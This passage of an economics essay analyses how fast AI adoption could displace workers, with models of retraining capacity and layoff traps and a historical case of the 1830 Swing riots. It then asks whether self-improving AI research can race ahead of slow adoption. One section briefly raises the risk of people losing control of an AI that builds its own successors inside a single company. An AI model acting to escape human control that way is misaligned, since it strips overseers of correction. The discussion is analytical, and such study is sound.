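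*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that most models of technology and jobs compare the economy before and after a change and skip the years in between. The model by Korinek and colleagues is an exception. In it, about 7 percent of workers in cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work) leave in a normal year, and employers lay people off only when they need to cut staff faster than that.

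Slow automation still harms some people. The insurer's staff keep their jobs, but each year 35 people who would have become claims handlers have to find other work.

### A limited capacity to retrain and rehire

People who lose their jobs compete for a limited supply of instructors, training places and job openings. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) asks what happens when people lose their jobs faster than the economy can absorb them.

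In the model, AI eventually automates 35 percent of all work, and its adoption follows an S-shaped curve. Adoption rises from 10 to 90 percent of its final level in 14.6 years on the slower path and 4.4 years on the faster one. The total number of jobs lost is the same on both paths.

At most 2.6 percent of the workforce can complete the move to a new job in a year. The move takes a worker nine or ten months on average if nobody else is waiting to make it. The average rises to about 15 months if 2 percent of the workforce is waiting, and to almost four years if 10 percent is.

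Some people leave the labor force for good, for example by retiring early or going on disability insurance. The long wait discourages them, and so does the prospect of lower pay afterward, because many retrained workers enter the same occupations at once.

| | Slower path | Faster path |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Job losses in the peak year, share of workforce | 2.6% | 8.75% |
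| Displaced workers who leave the labor force for good | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| The same, with half the capacity | 24.4% | 45.3% |

Levy Yeyati set the model so that its 8.0 percent exit rate would match a January 2024 survey of Americans who had lost their jobs. The model's finding is the rise to 26 percent, which in a workforce of 170 million would mean more than nine million additional people out of work for good.

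The faster path also delivers the benefits of AI sooner. To make up for the lost work, AI would have to raise labor productivity by 12.0 percent in total. If people out of the labor force value their time at 58 percent of earnings, 7.2 percent is enough. Doubling the capacity to retrain and place people lowers that figure to 3.4 percent, so a country with more capacity can adopt AI faster and still make up for the lost work.

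Employers have little reason to take this into account, because a firm choosing between automating now and waiting doesn't pay the cost to other job seekers. A worker who loses a job at the peak of the slower path makes the line for jobs longer, which costs the others in it the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. If the worker loses the job five years later, the cost is 0.46 years.

The weakest part of the model is the capacity, which Levy Yeyati did not estimate but set equal to peak job losses on the slower path. For the United States, that would be about 4.5 million people a year. The main federal program trained 37,119 laid-off workers in its 2024 program year. But most people find new work without any program, so the real limit probably depends more on how fast employers create jobs. The amount of automation also matters a lot. If AI eventually automates 25 percent of work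 instead of 35 percent, the gain needed for the faster path falls from 7.2 percent to 3.8 percent.

The likely speed of adoption seems to fall between these two paths. The growth in American businesses' use of AI implies a slope of about 0.5, at which adoption would take almost nine years to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

Other evidence suggests that capacity is tight. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers may need to change occupations over the next decade. The range is 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast firms automate and how that affects demand for labor. Only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential.

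*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US, a nonprofit that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded in 2026, has more than $500 million for training and related programs. That is about $45 per person for 11 million people.

AI may also remove some of the routes people use to change occupations. Testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees American labor policy, describes "gateway" jobs, such as bookkeeping and customer service, from which workers move up to better-paid ones. Half of the ten largest occupations with high exposure to AI are gateway jobs.

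### Unemployment or lower pay

In the model by Korinek and colleagues, displaced workers keep looking for jobs. Some stay unemployed because changing occupations is hard, and because pay for cognitive work falls so slowly that employers lay off people they would have kept at a lower wage.

Without AI, the unemployment rate in the model is 3.8 percent. With AI, it reaches 3.9 percent by the start of 2030 in the modest scenario, 4.6 percent in the substantial one and 11.9 percent in the extreme one. The American rate peaked at just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis.

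Speed accounts for only part of the 11.9 percent. The extreme scenario also assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people and that changing occupations is much harder than usual. In normal times, an hour spent looking for work outside a person's own group of occupations is 17 percent as effective as an hour spent looking inside it. The extreme scenario lowers this to 4 percent, a figure the researchers chose by judgment because AI hasn't yet displaced enough people for them to measure it.

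The results also depend on how quickly pay adjusts. The table shows the extreme scenario at the start of 2030 under different assumptions.

| How fast cognitive pay moves toward the level that would employ everyone | Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | Cognitive unemployment | GDP, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −42.2% | 2.6% | +36.6% |
| Half of the gap each year (main version) | −11.5% | 17.9% | +32.4% |
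| A quarter of the gap each year | −2.9% | 21.7% | +30.5% |
| A tenth of the gap each year | +2.8% | 24.0% | +29.2% |

With fully flexible pay, AI causes no extra unemployment, but cognitive workers earn 42 percent less than they would have without it. A low unemployment rate would therefore be poor evidence that AI had done workers little harm. The rate would also exclude people in Levy Yeyati's model who give up looking for work, because statisticians count only job seekers as unemployed.

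### When layoffs shrink the market

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms automate more than is good for them as a group because laid-off workers are also customers, and each firm bears only part of the sales lost when it replaces staff with AI. The problem gets worse as the number of firms grows. A firm with nine equal rivals, for example, bears only a tenth of the lost sales.

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) shows how a town could get stuck this way. The title refers to the "big push", an old idea in development economics. A factory that would lose money on its own may be profitable if many others open at the same time, because each factory's workers spend their wages on the others' goods.

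Suppose the law offices, accountants and design studios in a town can each keep a team that costs $1 million a year or replace it with AI. A firm with a team keeps 50 cents of every dollar of sales after paying for AI, while a firm without one keeps 30 cents because it uses more AI per dollar of sales. Clients from outside the town bring each firm $4.8 million of business, and employees spend half their pay on the town's services.

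If every firm keeps its team, each sells $5.3 million and earns $1.65 million in profit. If every firm automates, each sells $4.8 million and earns $1.44 million. All are worse off, but none can gain by rebuilding its team alone, because the team would bring in an extra 20 cents per dollar of sales, or $960,000 on $4.8 million, and would cost $1 million.

The trap works only under certain conditions:

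- Teams earn more per dollar of sales, but cost the same in good years and bad.
- Laid-off workers don't quickly find similar pay nearby.
- Local wages don't fall so far that rebuilding a team becomes cheap.
- More of the money leaves town when firms automate, as AI fees or as profits for outside owners.

The choice between automating and keeping a team also has to be close. In the example, both outcomes are possible only if a team costs between about $960,000 and $1.07 million. Below that range, firms keep their teams whatever the others do, and above it, they all automate. Fast adoption makes the trap more likely because it's harder to find another job when every office in town is cutting staff.

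The usual reply is that owners spend or invest the money that firms save on wages. *The AI Layoff Trap* makes the extreme assumption in its basic model that owners spend nothing on what their industry sells, but finds that relaxing this assumption doesn't remove the problem. Banerjee and Wang find that the trap can exist even if residents own all the firms, because an automated firm still sends more of each dollar to an AI company elsewhere.

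But the reply is strong for a whole country, because the fees that leave one town pay for chips, power plants and data centers, and for the people who build them. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI, so investment is very high. A central bank can also cut interest rates when spending falls.

A national slump of this kind therefore seems unlikely while investment in AI is booming. A slump would be more plausible if the boom ended just as layoffs peaked, or in a town that depends on office jobs. Korinek and his coauthors leave this feedback out, so they can't use their model to test it. Adding it could raise the diffusion share while lowering output, since weak sales would lead some firms to adopt AI when they otherwise wouldn't.

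### Can delay make job losses worse?

If rapid adoption harms workers, slowing it should help them when it spreads the changes over more years. It may not help if firms put off changes for a long time and then make them all at once.

Recessions are a natural time for companies to reorganize. A company with plenty of orders can't spare people for the work, and its managers avoid layoffs that would start a fight with the staff. When orders fall, reorganizing loses the company fewer sales, and the layoffs may happen anyway.

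*Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, 2020) found that nearly all the decline in American routine jobs, such as clerical and assembly work, occurred in recessions, and that the jobs didn't return when the economy recovered. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn, 2018) used online job ads to study the recession that began in 2007. It reports that employers in the worst-hit cities raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere, and that the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015. Investment in equipment also rose more in those cities, which suggests that firms were replacing routine work with machines and more skilled people.

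Other economists doubt this explanation. Alicia Sasser Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance found that employers ask for more skills when applicants are plentiful, which can happen without new technology. Employers did so, for instance, when many veterans came home from Iraq and Afghanistan. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 countries for *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017) and found that in recent recoveries, industries with more routine work or more robots did not regain jobs more slowly than others.

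The 2020 recession in the United States didn't fit the pattern either. Employment returned to its earlier peak less than two and a half years after the pandemic began, whereas it took more than six years after the 2007 recession. There is fairly good evidence that some American firms restructured after 2007, but much weaker evidence that recessions generally speed up automation.

AI might still produce a burst, because a company can within weeks expand its use of a tool it already pays for. Suppose AI could affect half of all paid work by 2030, as in the extreme scenario, but people used it for only a fifth of that work. AI would then be doing or assisting 10 percent of all paid work and could affect another 40 percent. If a recession led firms to start using AI for a quarter of that 40 percent within two years, AI would be doing or assisting another 10 percent of all paid work. In the substantial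 scenario, it takes until 2030 to reach a total of 12 percent.

A recession also slows adoption at firms that need to spend heavily before AI is useful to them, since they have less cash and banks lend less. The burst would come mainly from firms that had already reorganized or that needed only to cut staff.

Growth models that use a smooth adoption curve can't show job losses bunching in particular years. Two economies that had adopted AI to the same extent by 2030 could have had very different job losses in their worst year. This matters because, in Levy Yeyati's model, job losses become permanent when many workers lose their jobs in the same year.

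### Threshing machines and the English riots of 1830 to 1832

Farm workers in southern England used to spend much of the winter threshing, or beating grain from the stalks by hand. Andrew Meikle built a successful threshing machine in Scotland in 1786. English farmers adopted it during the wars with France, when workers were scarce. When the wars ended in 1815, soldiers came home to look for work.

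In August 1830, after two poor harvests, laborers in Kent began smashing threshing machines. The unrest spread across much of the country, with almost 3,000 incidents by 1832. The Swing riots were named after "Captain Swing," the name on threatening letters to farmers.

In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth use newspaper advertisements to identify parishes where farmers had threshing machines, and show that riots were more common there. That link could have been a coincidence, so they also use differences in soil. Heavy soils suit wheat, which the early machines threshed best, and parishes with more heavy soil had both more machines and more riots. This is good evidence that the machines were a cause of the riots, though wheat-growing areas may have differed in other ways that made winters harder for the poor.

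The machines caused less unrest where laborers could find other work, and more where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had made the poor poorer. So the number of jobs lost to machines explains only part of the unrest, and laborers' chances of finding other work explain some of the rest.

Slow adoption of the threshing machine didn't prevent the Swing riots, which began in 1830, 44 years after Andrew Meikle invented the machine. Laborers had got by when work was plentiful, but after the bad harvests they couldn't do without their winter threshing wages.

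The government responded to the riots by executing 19 people and sending almost 500 to Australia. Even so, the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that many farmers were slow to bring the machines back. In a growth model, that delay means a lower diffusion share for years.

Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, found that the riots also led nearby English constituencies to elect more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The following year, the new House of Commons passed the Great Reform Act, which gave the vote to more men, but not to the farm laborers.

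Office workers who lose their jobs to AI can vote, so they have less need to destroy property. They could elect politicians who reserve work for people, tax AI or pay compensation. Reserving work or taxing AI would slow its spread. Raimondo told Boak that AI could bring "a certain level of unemployment that could destabilize our country and our democracy," but nobody has a good estimate of that level.

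In the extreme scenario, the economy could afford to compensate the losers. Korinek and colleagues calculate that compensation of about 9 percent of GDP a year would keep cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI. That's roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, and everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. But Congress would have to create the program within a few years, while unemployment was rising.

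### What has happened to employment so far

AI has had little visible effect on total employment. The clearest signs of trouble are in hiring, especially of young people for office jobs.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs.

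The entry-level share of job ads also fell in industries that use a lot of AI. In the year to June 2026 it was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

The report cautions that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. In February, the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) had already listed overhiring alongside automation as a cause, and dated the start of the decline to late 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and as late as September 2023 fewer than 4 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau they used AI, so AI can hardly have started the decline. During 2022, however, the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates from near zero to more than 4 percent.

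The 1.5 million figure also depends on the trend line, which predicts 33.4 million of these jobs, while the country has about 31.9 million. The gap would disappear if other factors, such as an aging population, would have slowed white-collar job growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year after 2019. The figures on entry-level job ads are a little more convincing because they compare industries. But technology companies, which use the most AI, also did a lot of the overhiring in 2021 and 2022.

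AI now does enough work to explain some of the gap, though. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people did about 1.4 percent of all paid work with AI in mid-2026, and their scenarios assume that AI does 50 to 90 percent of that work alone. On those assumptions, AI does the work of one to two million Americans. The number of jobs lost may be smaller, because firms may buy more of a service when it becomes cheaper, and AI also creates some new work.

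Earlier studies disagree. A September 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reports that American companies adopting AI reduced their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13 percent, while effects in Denmark were smaller than 1 percent. The review predates today's agents, so it probably offers little evidence about the current effect.

The example of the insurer would lead us to expect slower hiring at this speed, without mass layoffs. White-collar employment has shrunk by about 0.6 percent a year since April 2023, and employers can manage that by not replacing some of the people who leave. About 7 percent leave each year, so AI would have to remove jobs more than ten times as fast before employers in general had to lay people off. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent between mid-2026 and 2030, with most of the fall after 2027. Layoffs could therefore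 stay low for some time and then rise quickly, so the absence of mass layoffs today is weak evidence that there will be none in 2029.

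## Whether AI research can accelerate while the wider economy lags

Unions, licensing boards and cautious managers can slow customers' adoption of AI, but they have little power over the companies that build it. An AI company can use a new model to work on its own code the day the model finishes training, without permission from a union or licensing board. If AI then improves itself fast enough, social frictions might delay the upheaval by only a few years, and the AI that hospitals eventually adopt would be far more capable.

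The most serious objection to the importance of social frictions is that AI research could accelerate while the wider economy lags. This objection depends on whether AI research can keep speeding up by itself and on how little it needs from the rest of the economy.

### How AI research could feed on itself

Researchers at an AI company think of changes to how models learn, write code to test them, run experiments on the company's chips and keep the changes that work. AI that does part of this work adds to the company's research labor. With more labor, the company finds more improvements, and the improved AI then does more of the research.

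Diminishing returns slow the loop in which AI improves AI research, because researchers find the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot that helps people pick apples. The robot quickly clears the branches it can reach and leaves the high ones to people. Research progress likewise jumps and then slows again, unless the jump produces an AI that can find harder improvements.

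Growth models describe this contest with one equation:

growth rate of A = ν × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the quality of AI software, meaning how much ability a company gets from a given set of chips. R is research effort, and ν is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles what they find, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

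The returns to research, r = λ/β, are how many times software eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. If AI does all the research, better software means more research effort from the same chips. Progress then speeds up if r is above one and slows down if it is below one. The table assumes that λ is 1, the number of chips stays fixed, and the first doubling takes six months.

| Returns to research (r) | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
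|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 5.2 months | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.7 years |

Korinek and colleagues set r at about 0.35 for research in the economy as a whole. At that value, the second doubling would take almost 22 months. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if research on AI software yields much higher returns than research in most fields.

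Economists can estimate r by dividing the growth of software quality by the growth of research effort. But AI companies have added both researchers and chips for experiments, so an estimate that counts only the researchers overstates r.

The supply of chips also limits how much extra labor can achieve. If experiments account for half the cost of research and the elasticity of substitution between chips and labor is 0.5, unlimited free AI labor would only double research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data don't settle whether labor can replace chips. One version of their equations implied that it can do so fairly easily, but the other, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading models, implied that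 it can't.

AI could also design better chips or help build more of them. The research group Forethought, in *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, gives about 50 percent odds that the software loop alone would sustain accelerating progress, 65 percent for better chip technology, and 80 percent for chip production. These are judgments rather than measurements, but their order poses a problem for the view that AI will outpace society. The software loop has the lowest odds even though it needs the least from outside, and chip production, which has the highest, needs factories.

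### What Davidson's models add to the growth forecasts

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models the loop in detail. It assumes that enough computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, would let AI do any cognitive task. In the model, as AI becomes more capable, it takes over more of the research on chips and software, and investors put more money into both.

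Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He gave about even odds that it would take less than three years, and a one-in-four chance that it would take less than one. The question is about what AI could do, so a hospital's refusal to use it would hardly affect the answer.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate growth model that covers research in other sectors as well as AI. The model has two feedback loops: progress in one field can make research in another more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors.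 The model then reaches a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent a singularity if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

The economic loop depends on customers. If ordinary firms adopt AI slowly, output rises slowly and funds less research. A modeler who wanted to add social frictions could start with how fast firms adopt AI, and with the 5 percent.

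Anton Korinek co-wrote both this model and the scenarios for 2030, in which research adds well under 1 percent to labor productivity. The results differ because of what each model leaves out. In the scenarios, a fixed share of GDP goes to research, so AI increases research only by increasing GDP. Physical tasks, which AI doesn't speed up, also hold research back. Even in the extreme scenario, research spending is only about 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. An increase of that size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but most of the gain would take decades.

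The scenarios also don't model research leading to better AI. Korinek and colleagues choose the gain per task by hand and describe any gains from AI improving itself as "hard-coded" into it. Their small research effect is therefore not evidence against AI rapidly improving itself. A modeler who expected that to happen would raise the share of tasks affected and the gain per task.

### Signs that AI research has sped up

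*RSI Is the New AGI* reports, from Anthropic's figures, that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. Writing code is only part of research, so this doesn't mean that progress is eight times as fast. In the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Thomas Kwa estimates that the increase in code makes an individual researcher more than twice as productive.

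METR also investigated Anthropic from the inside. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI and saw no bottleneck ahead. But outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

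The blogger nostalgebraist, writing in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, trained to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may just have benefited later from the same training method. An assessment based partly on internal evidence deserves more weight than a reading of public scores, but this explanation is hard to dismiss while that evidence is redacted.

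In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss falls as the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that publishing this record gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but that shared safety measures were more urgent.

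Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to results from 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

The record doesn't show that AI caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale pretraining for two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power it already had. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the mathematician and philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. OpenAI acknowledges that the test data are limited.

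Pretraining is also only part of progress. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the finished models became far more useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. Pretraining is improving again, so companies now have both sources of progress, which is a good reason to expect fast improvement in 2027 whether or not the loop sustains itself.

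A doubling of speed can't settle that second question, because adding AI labor speeds up research at first even if r is well below one. The pace shows only later whether returns are diminishing too fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accordingly changed his mind a lot about how soon AI will automate AI research but only moderately about what happens next. He thinks the speedup rules out the tightest limits from computing power, but not limits that appear later. METR (2026), in a note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, lists data, chips and experiments among the things that could make an acceleration fade, but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

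Forecasts of the full automation of AI research are fairly close together. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives at least 60 percent odds that AI will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. A simple model Kwa published in February 2026 predicts that AI will automate 99 percent of AI research in about 2032.

### What AI companies still need from outside

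Chips are the hardest input to speed up. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Building permits and grid connections also delay new data centers. A company can improve its software on the chips it already has, but it then has to divide computing time between experiments and customers.

Data may matter more than algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public data. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. AI can filter data and write some of its own. But if the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, research also depends on people and businesses that supply data the companies don't have.

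Slow adoption can hold back the research loop by limiting revenue. Suppose an AI company takes in $40 billion a year and spends $80 billion, with investors supplying the difference. If spending triples every year while revenue only doubles, investors have to supply $160 billion the next year and $560 billion the year after. They might do so for a while if they expect enormous profits. Anthropic, which has prepared to sell shares to the public, says in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold.

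Investors' patience matters much less if the software loop is strong, because a company whose software gets twice as much out of the same chips every few months doesn't need to triple its spending. Slow adoption by customers would therefore hold back progress most where it depends on ever larger data centers.

A company can also keep its best model for its own researchers. OpenAI has an unreleased model well ahead of GPT-6.2. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future ones internal. Keeping a model internal leaves more chips for research, but the model brings in no sales and adds almost nothing to GDP. A modeler who estimates the share of tasks AI affects from the best existing model would therefore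 count work that no customer can yet buy.

Some of the employees in the Axios report think training should stop. They have bargaining power for now, because only a few hundred people know how to train a leading model and a rival would gladly hire them. That power shrinks once AI can do their research, because a walkout would then delay the company much less. Staff who want to impose conditions therefore have more reason to act before full automation than after.

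Governments could more easily stop AI research than make hospitals use AI, because they would need to control only a few companies with large, visible data centers. Deciding what to limit is harder. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on levels of pretraining loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but warns that pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Companies held at a limit could still improve their models through reinforcement learning, or use the time to find better training methods. Similarly, if AI keeps doing research during the 60-to-90-day wait that Dario Amodei has proposed, a company may make up some of the lost time afterward.

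### Which effects need wide adoption

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between what AI can do, where people deploy it, and how far society changes as a result. A fast research loop guarantees improvement in what AI can do, but not wider deployment or social change.

Suppose the loop succeeds and by 2030 AI can affect all cognitive work, which Korinek and colleagues put at 62.4 percent of paid work. Suppose also that the gain per task reaches the extreme scenario's 0.80, but people use AI for only 20 percent of the affected work, as in the modest scenario. The short formula gives

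0.6 × 0.624 × 0.20 × 0.80 ≈ 0.06,

a rise in TFP of about 6 percent. With the extreme scenario's diffusion share of 60 percent, the rise would be 18 percent. Better AI would probably also raise the diffusion share, so 6 percent is a cautious figure. It is still almost twice the gain in the substantial scenario, with half as much diffusion. Capability can therefore make up for a good deal of slow adoption, though 6 percent over several years is nowhere near explosive growth.

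GDP, average wages and unemployment depend on what millions of firms do, but AI can have other serious effects with only one user. An intelligence agency with one strong model can look for flaws in widely used software. A government can use AI to watch its citizens even if no private firm adopts it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* connects the danger of people losing control of an AI system with AI that builds its own successors, and this danger could arise inside one company before its model has any customers. Slow diffusion does not protect against these risks, and people who judge AI's progress by economic statistics may overlook them.

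Many benefits of AI depend on both research and the wider economy. One laboratory with a good model can discover a drug, but curing patients requires trials, a regulator's approval, factories and doctors who prescribe it. AI can also affect wages before an employer buys any, because the employer can use the threat of AI in pay negotiations.

If AI progressed rapidly in the laboratory but firms adopted it slowly, they would also have more work left to automate suddenly, for instance during a recession. In the example, people would still be doing half of all paid work without using the AI that could affect it.

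## How much these factors change the forecasts

Most of these factors affect a forecast by changing the terms of the short formula for AI's effect on TFP, labor share × m × d × a. The simplest way to see how much they matter is to vary those terms and recalculate.

### Recalculating the extreme scenario

At the start of 2030 in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI affects half of all paid work, people use it for 60 percent of that work, and the gain per task is 0.80. The formula gives

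0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144,

or a TFP gain of about 14 percent.

If AI is just as capable but people use it for only 20 percent of the affected work, the overall gain drops to 0.048, a third as much. If firms also add AI to their old procedures without reorganizing, and the gain per task is 0.45 instead of 0.80, the overall gain drops to 0.027. Licensing laws that kept AI out of 22 percent of the work it could otherwise affect would lower it further, to 0.021.

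The short formula is imprecise for changes this large, so the last column uses the model's full cost equation, holding wages and the return on capital at their levels without AI.

| Change to the extreme scenario | Short formula | Full cost equation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 13.0% |
| Diffusion share of 0.2 | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Also a gain per task of 0.45 | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Also an affected task share of 0.39 | 2.1% | 1.9% |

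If only the diffusion share is lowered, to represent slow adoption, the model's equations put GDP about 12 percent above the path without AI, compared with 32 percent in the original scenario. The 12 percent figure doesn't subtract anything for unemployment. Growth would average about 5 percent a year from mid-2026 to 2030, more than twice the usual American rate, but this would be an ordinary boom rather than the extreme growth originally forecast.

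Some people in the industry expect something like this combination. Anthropic's Jack Clark told NPR that AI will keep improving very fast but spread "more slowly" than most people assume (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*). Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says the extreme scenario would probably require both self-improving AI and quick adoption.

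A diffusion share of 20 percent is pessimistic, though. American businesses' use of AI is roughly on pace to reach 40 percent by 2030, which would give a TFP gain of about 10 percent.

### Delays, permanent losses and transfers

A forecast for 2030 looks much the same whether a gain is delayed or never comes, so the table extends the extreme scenario's adoption curve to 2035. It keeps the other terms at their 2030 values and applies the short formula.

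| | TFP gain, start of 2030 | TFP gain, start of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme scenario | 14% | 24% |
| Adoption runs two years late | 6% | 22% |
| A third of the affected work reserved for people | 10% | 16% |

Delays lower the forecasts for 2030 more than those for 2035, which they barely change. Reorganization, permits, safety trials and union rules on notice and consent mostly cause delays of this kind. High AI prices do too, as long as costs keep falling.

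Laws and customs that reserve work for people reduce the gain from AI for as long as they last. A rule that a professional must check every result also reduces it once the checking adds nothing. The gain is also smaller when workers lose rents, because part of what the firm saves is only a transfer from them.

Markups and bargaining over pay mainly affect who gets the gain. If AI companies took a quarter of the saving and nobody used less AI as a result, TFP would still rise by 14 percent, but users would keep only 11 percentage points of that gain. The supply of capital also affects who gets the gain. In the substantial scenario, average pay is 1.9 percent higher than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the increase would be about 5.5 percent if investors supplied all the capital firms wanted at an unchanged return.

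The automation share doesn't appear in the short formula, because AI makes a piece of work cheaper by the same amount whether it replaces the worker or assists one. But the share affects how much capital firms need. Suppose unions or managers lowered the share from 90 to 50 percent in the extreme scenario, and everyone who lost a job found another. By the model's equations, the GDP gain would be about a fifth smaller, but the labor share would be about six percentage points higher, enough to raise workers' total income.

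Slower adoption can prevent some permanent losses. In Levy Yeyati's model, a fast transition pushes many more people out of the labor force for good than a slow one, so a country that adopts AI slowly may have lower output in 2030 but more people working in 2040.

### Adding frictions to GATE

Epoch AI has tried adding frictions to *GATE*, its model in which a single planner invests the world's output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that in the default version, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. They then switched on three add-ons at once:

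- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to automate more than 30 percent of tasks.
- People whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks, so the remaining human tasks hold output back more.

With the add-ons, the model still forecast that the world economy would grow by 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still became explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho had expected the add-ons to change the forecasts more.

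The result is a problem for critics who think weak links and nervous investors are enough to rule out fast growth. It is much weaker evidence about slow adoption, because GATE counts a task as automated once AI can do it. A hospital that waits five years to use a capable system would not change the 12 percent figure. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model leaves out both diffusion and market power.

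GATE's near-term growth path looks far too high. In the default version, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, put current growth at about 2 percent.

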